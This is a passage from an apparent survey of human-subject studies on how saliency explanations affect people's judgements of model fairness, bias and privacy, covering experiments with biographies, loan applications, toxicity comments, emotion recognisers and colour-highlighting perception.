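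A score used as a training target therefore shouldn't also be used to test whether the training worked. Kennedy and colleagues, for example, report that "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by SOC score, but they had trained the classifier to lower that score. Its false positives on news articles are much better evidence. Wehner and Fritz (2025) followed the same principle in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They trained a language model against probes, then tested it with probes they had held back and with newly trained ones.

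A classifier trained on copies of texts with the identity terms swapped learns to give the same answer for each of those terms, so low individual unfairness on them is weak evidence that it treats the groups alike. An auditor could swap names or other identity terms that the developer didn't use in training, and compare error rates on real texts about each group.

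## Studies of people judging models from explanations

A saliency audit usually ends with a person looking at highlighted words and judging how far to trust the model, whether it is biased, or whether one of its predictions is wrong. An explanation can affect these judgements differently. For example, it can lower people's trust in a model without helping them find its mistakes.

### Overriding a model that uses gendered words

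Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people to decide whether 14 biographies from the *Bias in Bios* collection belonged to professors or teachers. Everyone saw a model's recommendation for each biography and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. A third saw no explanation. Another third saw LIME highlights from a model that used only words related to the two jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights from a model that used only words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband", and proxies such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone saw the same recommendations.

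The recommendations were right for eight of the 14 biographies. All six mistakes followed stereotypes: three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors.

People who saw gendered words rated the model's fairness at 2.54 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.53 among people who saw job-related words. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, they also overrode 4.5 percentage points more of the model's recommendations. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%.

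However, the extra overrides did not improve accuracy. Participants labelled 59.5% of the biographies correctly without explanations, 58.0% with gendered highlights and 56.9% with job-related ones, and these differences were not statistically significant. The model alone would have scored 57%. Someone who overrode 40% of its recommendations at random would have scored 51%, so participants learned something from reading the biographies, but the highlights didn't help them learn more.

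Gendered highlights still made the results more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, while job-related highlights widened it. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted were more willing to call a woman a professor and a man a teacher, whatever the person's real job. This narrowed the gap because the model's mistakes in the study were all women labelled as teachers or men labelled as professors. The researchers left out the opposite mistakes, such as a woman teacher labelled as a professor, which this tendency would not have corrected.

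The fairness questions were about the model's procedures, so it was reasonable to give the model that used gendered words a low rating. But that rating was a poor guide to which recommendations to override, because the other model had made exactly the same recommendations. In practice, an explanation may also mix gendered and job-related words, whereas each participant saw only one kind.

Schoeffer and colleagues also review earlier experiments, most of which found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. In one, people trusted a system about as much after an explanation that contained no information as after a real one. People also object less to a model's use of a sensitive attribute once they learn that it makes the model more accurate or evens out its error rates between groups.

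### Gender and its proxies

A reader can recognise "she" as a sign of gender at once, but a proxy is harder to recognise. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters by asking 350 people, in six groups of 45 to 69, to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications were short tables of facts, not texts. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college.

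The researchers had altered the data so that women repaid late more often, and the model learned to favour men. In each round of ten applicants, it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The study measured fairness as

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

which was 0.67 for the model alone. Three of the six groups also saw a bar chart of how much each fact counted for or against the applicant.

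After the first round, the researchers told all participants that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for discrimination. Some participants who saw universities also received a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. All participants then judged ten more applicants.

The table shows how participants' answers changed. "Cited unfairness" is the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model, and "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

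| What changed | Fact shown | Fairness rating | Cited unfairness | Women accepted | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | Gender | −0.89 | +33 points | −13 points | −0.13 |
| Explanations added | University | +0.11 (n.s.) | −3 points (n.s.) | −7 points | −0.10 |
| Bias and link to gender disclosed, no explanations | University | −0.42 | +16 points | +8 points (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) |
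| Bias and link to gender disclosed, with explanations | University | −0.66 | +22 points | +10 points | +0.16 |

Explanations helped people who could see gender notice the bias, but not people who could see only the university. In both groups, people who saw explanations accepted fewer women, so even those who noticed the bias didn't correct for it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a biased prediction. They also describe an earlier experiment in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the model's predictions were no longer available.

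The participants' comments help explain why the proxy was harder to spot. A negative bar next to "female" is easy to recognise as gender bias, but one next to "Bryn Mawr" looks like bias only to someone who knows that this is a women's college and suspects that the model treats it as a sign of gender. Many participants instead took the bar as information about the college, and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but couldn't tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. A reader who sees "Morehouse" or "headscarf" highlighted in a text has to make the same kind of connection.

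Disclosing both the bias and the link to gender made people notice the problem, with or without explanations. Only those who also had explanations made significantly fairer decisions, perhaps because they could see which applicants the model had marked down for their college. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog classifiers, however, telling people about possible cues did not change their median rating. The loan disclosures were more specific, giving the size of the bias and naming the colleges.

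Disclosure mostly reversed the harm from the explanations. People who received explanations and both disclosures had a parity only 0.03 higher than people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures, and the difference was not significant. Some of the improvement between rounds may have come from a survey that asked about fairness after the first round. Every group received at least one disclosure, so the study can't separate the survey's effect from that of disclosure.

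People were 2 to 4 points more accurate when they saw explanations, but this is not clearly a benefit, because the researchers measured accuracy against data in which they had made women repay late more often. A participant could therefore become more accurate by following the biased model.

Explanations that describe the bias directly may work better than ones that leave people to infer it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations designed to point out race bias in an AI system's parole recommendations. The paper reports that they reduced bias in people's decisions, but it found no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. The paper also says the fairness measure used in such an explanation is likely to affect how people behave.

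### Rating the bias in a prediction

Wang and colleagues tested whether people can use saliency to tell which predictions of a toxicity classifier are biased. They took 48 comments that mentioned race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B, and recruited six annotators. For each comment, an annotator first judged whether it was toxic, then saw explanations from three saliency methods. The methods were either all signed, showing whether a word counts for or against the prediction, or all unsigned, showing only how much it counts. The annotator rated from 1 to 5 how easy each explanation was to understand and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias.

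The researchers then calculated the correlation between the bias ratings and individual unfairness, the measure based on swapping identity terms.

| Method | Signed? | Correlation with individual unfairness | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | No | 0.433 | 2.92 |
| Attention | No | 0.402 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.342 | 2.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | Yes | 0.254 | 2.52 |
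| Gradient times input, L2 norm | No | 0.123 | 3.18 |
| Gradient times input, mean | Yes | −0.078 | 2.44 |

Annotators found explanations based on the L2 norm of gradient times input the easiest to understand, but these were among the least useful for recognising bias. Across the six methods, the correlation between ease of understanding and usefulness was about 0.01. An auditor would therefore have no reason to expect better judgements from a method because its explanations seem clear.

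The two versions of occlusion highlight the same words to the same degree and differ only in whether they show the sign. The unsigned version did slightly better, and four of the six annotators said that unsigned explanations helped them more. But with 48 comments, a correlation of 0.433 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.64, so the difference between the two versions could easily be chance.

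The study also lacks bias ratings from people who saw only the comment. Annotators may have guessed from the wording alone which comments a classifier would treat unfairly, and some of the 0.433 correlation could reflect those guesses. They also rated three explanations of the same comment, so an impression from one could have affected their rating of the next.

A saliency method can work well in an automatic check but badly for a human reader. The L2 norm of gradient times input had a fairness correlation of 0.49 on BERT and 0.32 on Qwen3-4B when a program read the scores of the identity terms. One possible reason it works less well for people is that a program compares the exact score of "black" across many comments, while a person mostly compares colours within one comment. If "black" is the darkest word in two comments, a reader may judge both predictions equally biased even if its score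 is ten times higher in one.

### Trusting a model with private information

Jaiswal and Mower Provost asked crowd workers which emotion recogniser they would trust to protect privacy. For each of 540 utterances, three workers saw the models' predictions, with highlighted words as explanations, and chose a model. One of the models had learned to rely on meaningless tokens such as "zq0". The researchers used this model as an attention check and discarded the 7% of responses in which workers chose it.

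The study compared a random sample of utterances with utterances that had high or low scores on its EP metric, which rises when a model stops using words that people associate with women or men. The table shows how often workers chose each model for privacy. The second column repeats each model's gender leakage on IEMOCAP for comparison.

| Model | Gender UAR | Chosen, random utterances | Chosen, high EP | Chosen, low EP |
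|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | 0.551 | 39% | 43% | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 0.562 | 33% | 38% | 24% |
| Bias fine-tuning | 0.621 | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Ordinary | 0.711 | 10% | 6% | 28% |
| Control, trained on gender | 0.820 | 6% | 3% | 11% |

On the random utterances, the workers' preferences ranked the five models correctly, from least to most leaky. This is a good result for people who had seen only highlighted words, but it covers just five models, and the researchers had trained one of them to leak.

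On utterances with low EP, the workers most often chose the ordinary model, which leaked more than any of the three designed to protect privacy. The columns differed only in which examples the workers saw. The models and the attacker's overall success against them were the same. Changing the examples cut the share of workers who trusted the augmented model from 43% to 21%. A company that wanted its model to look private could get much of this effect by choosing which explanations to show, even if all of them were accurate.

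The workers also chose a model to trust with recognising emotion. On random utterances, 35% chose the ordinary model and 2% chose the one with bias fine-tuning, although the two recognised valence about equally well. When people must pick one model, a slight preference can produce a large difference in votes, so these percentages don't measure how much the workers trusted each model.

### How people read the colours

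All these experiments assume that people read the highlighting as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* with 50 crowd workers, who each saw 150 short English reviews with words coloured to indicate importance. The workers rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers assigned the colours at random, so ratings should have depended on the colour and not on the word.

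Workers rated long words as more important than short ones with the same colour. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may make it more noticeable. Workers also gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to words with strong positive or negative meanings. A word's position in the sentence and the number of sentences the worker had already seen could also affect its rating. The effect of word length appeared again in a German study and in one that used real integrated gradients scores.

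Gendered words vary a lot in length. SHAP gave "she" and "maternity" equal scores for the CV screener that rejects CVs containing either word. A reader who sees both words in the same colour may still conclude that the longer word, "maternity", matters more.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the test with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. The colours were random in 64 cases and came from SHAP in 36. Word length mattered again. With random colours, the position of the word made no significant difference, so the earlier finding that position matters is less certain.

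The colours of neighbouring words also affected the ratings. With random colours, a word seemed more important if the word before it was darker and the two formed a common phrase. In "maternity leave", for example, a darker "maternity" might make "leave" seem more important. A darker neighbour that didn't belong to the same phrase made the word seem less important. The pattern was somewhat different with SHAP scores, where the word after the rated one had more influence within a phrase.

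These distortions were small compared with the effect of the colour itself. In the experiment with random colours, the test statistic was 581 for colour, 16 for word length and at most 1.5 for neighbouring words. This suggests that people mostly read the colours as intended, although the test statistic doesn't directly measure the size of each effect. The distortions are more likely to matter when an auditor compares two words with similar scores.

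Changing the display can reduce some of the errors people make when judging a word's importance from a saliency explanation. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bar charts, word length no longer affected people's ratings. They also fitted a statistical model to predict when people would over- or underestimate a word's importance, and adjusted the colours to compensate. This adjustment reduced the drift in ratings as workers went through the sentences.
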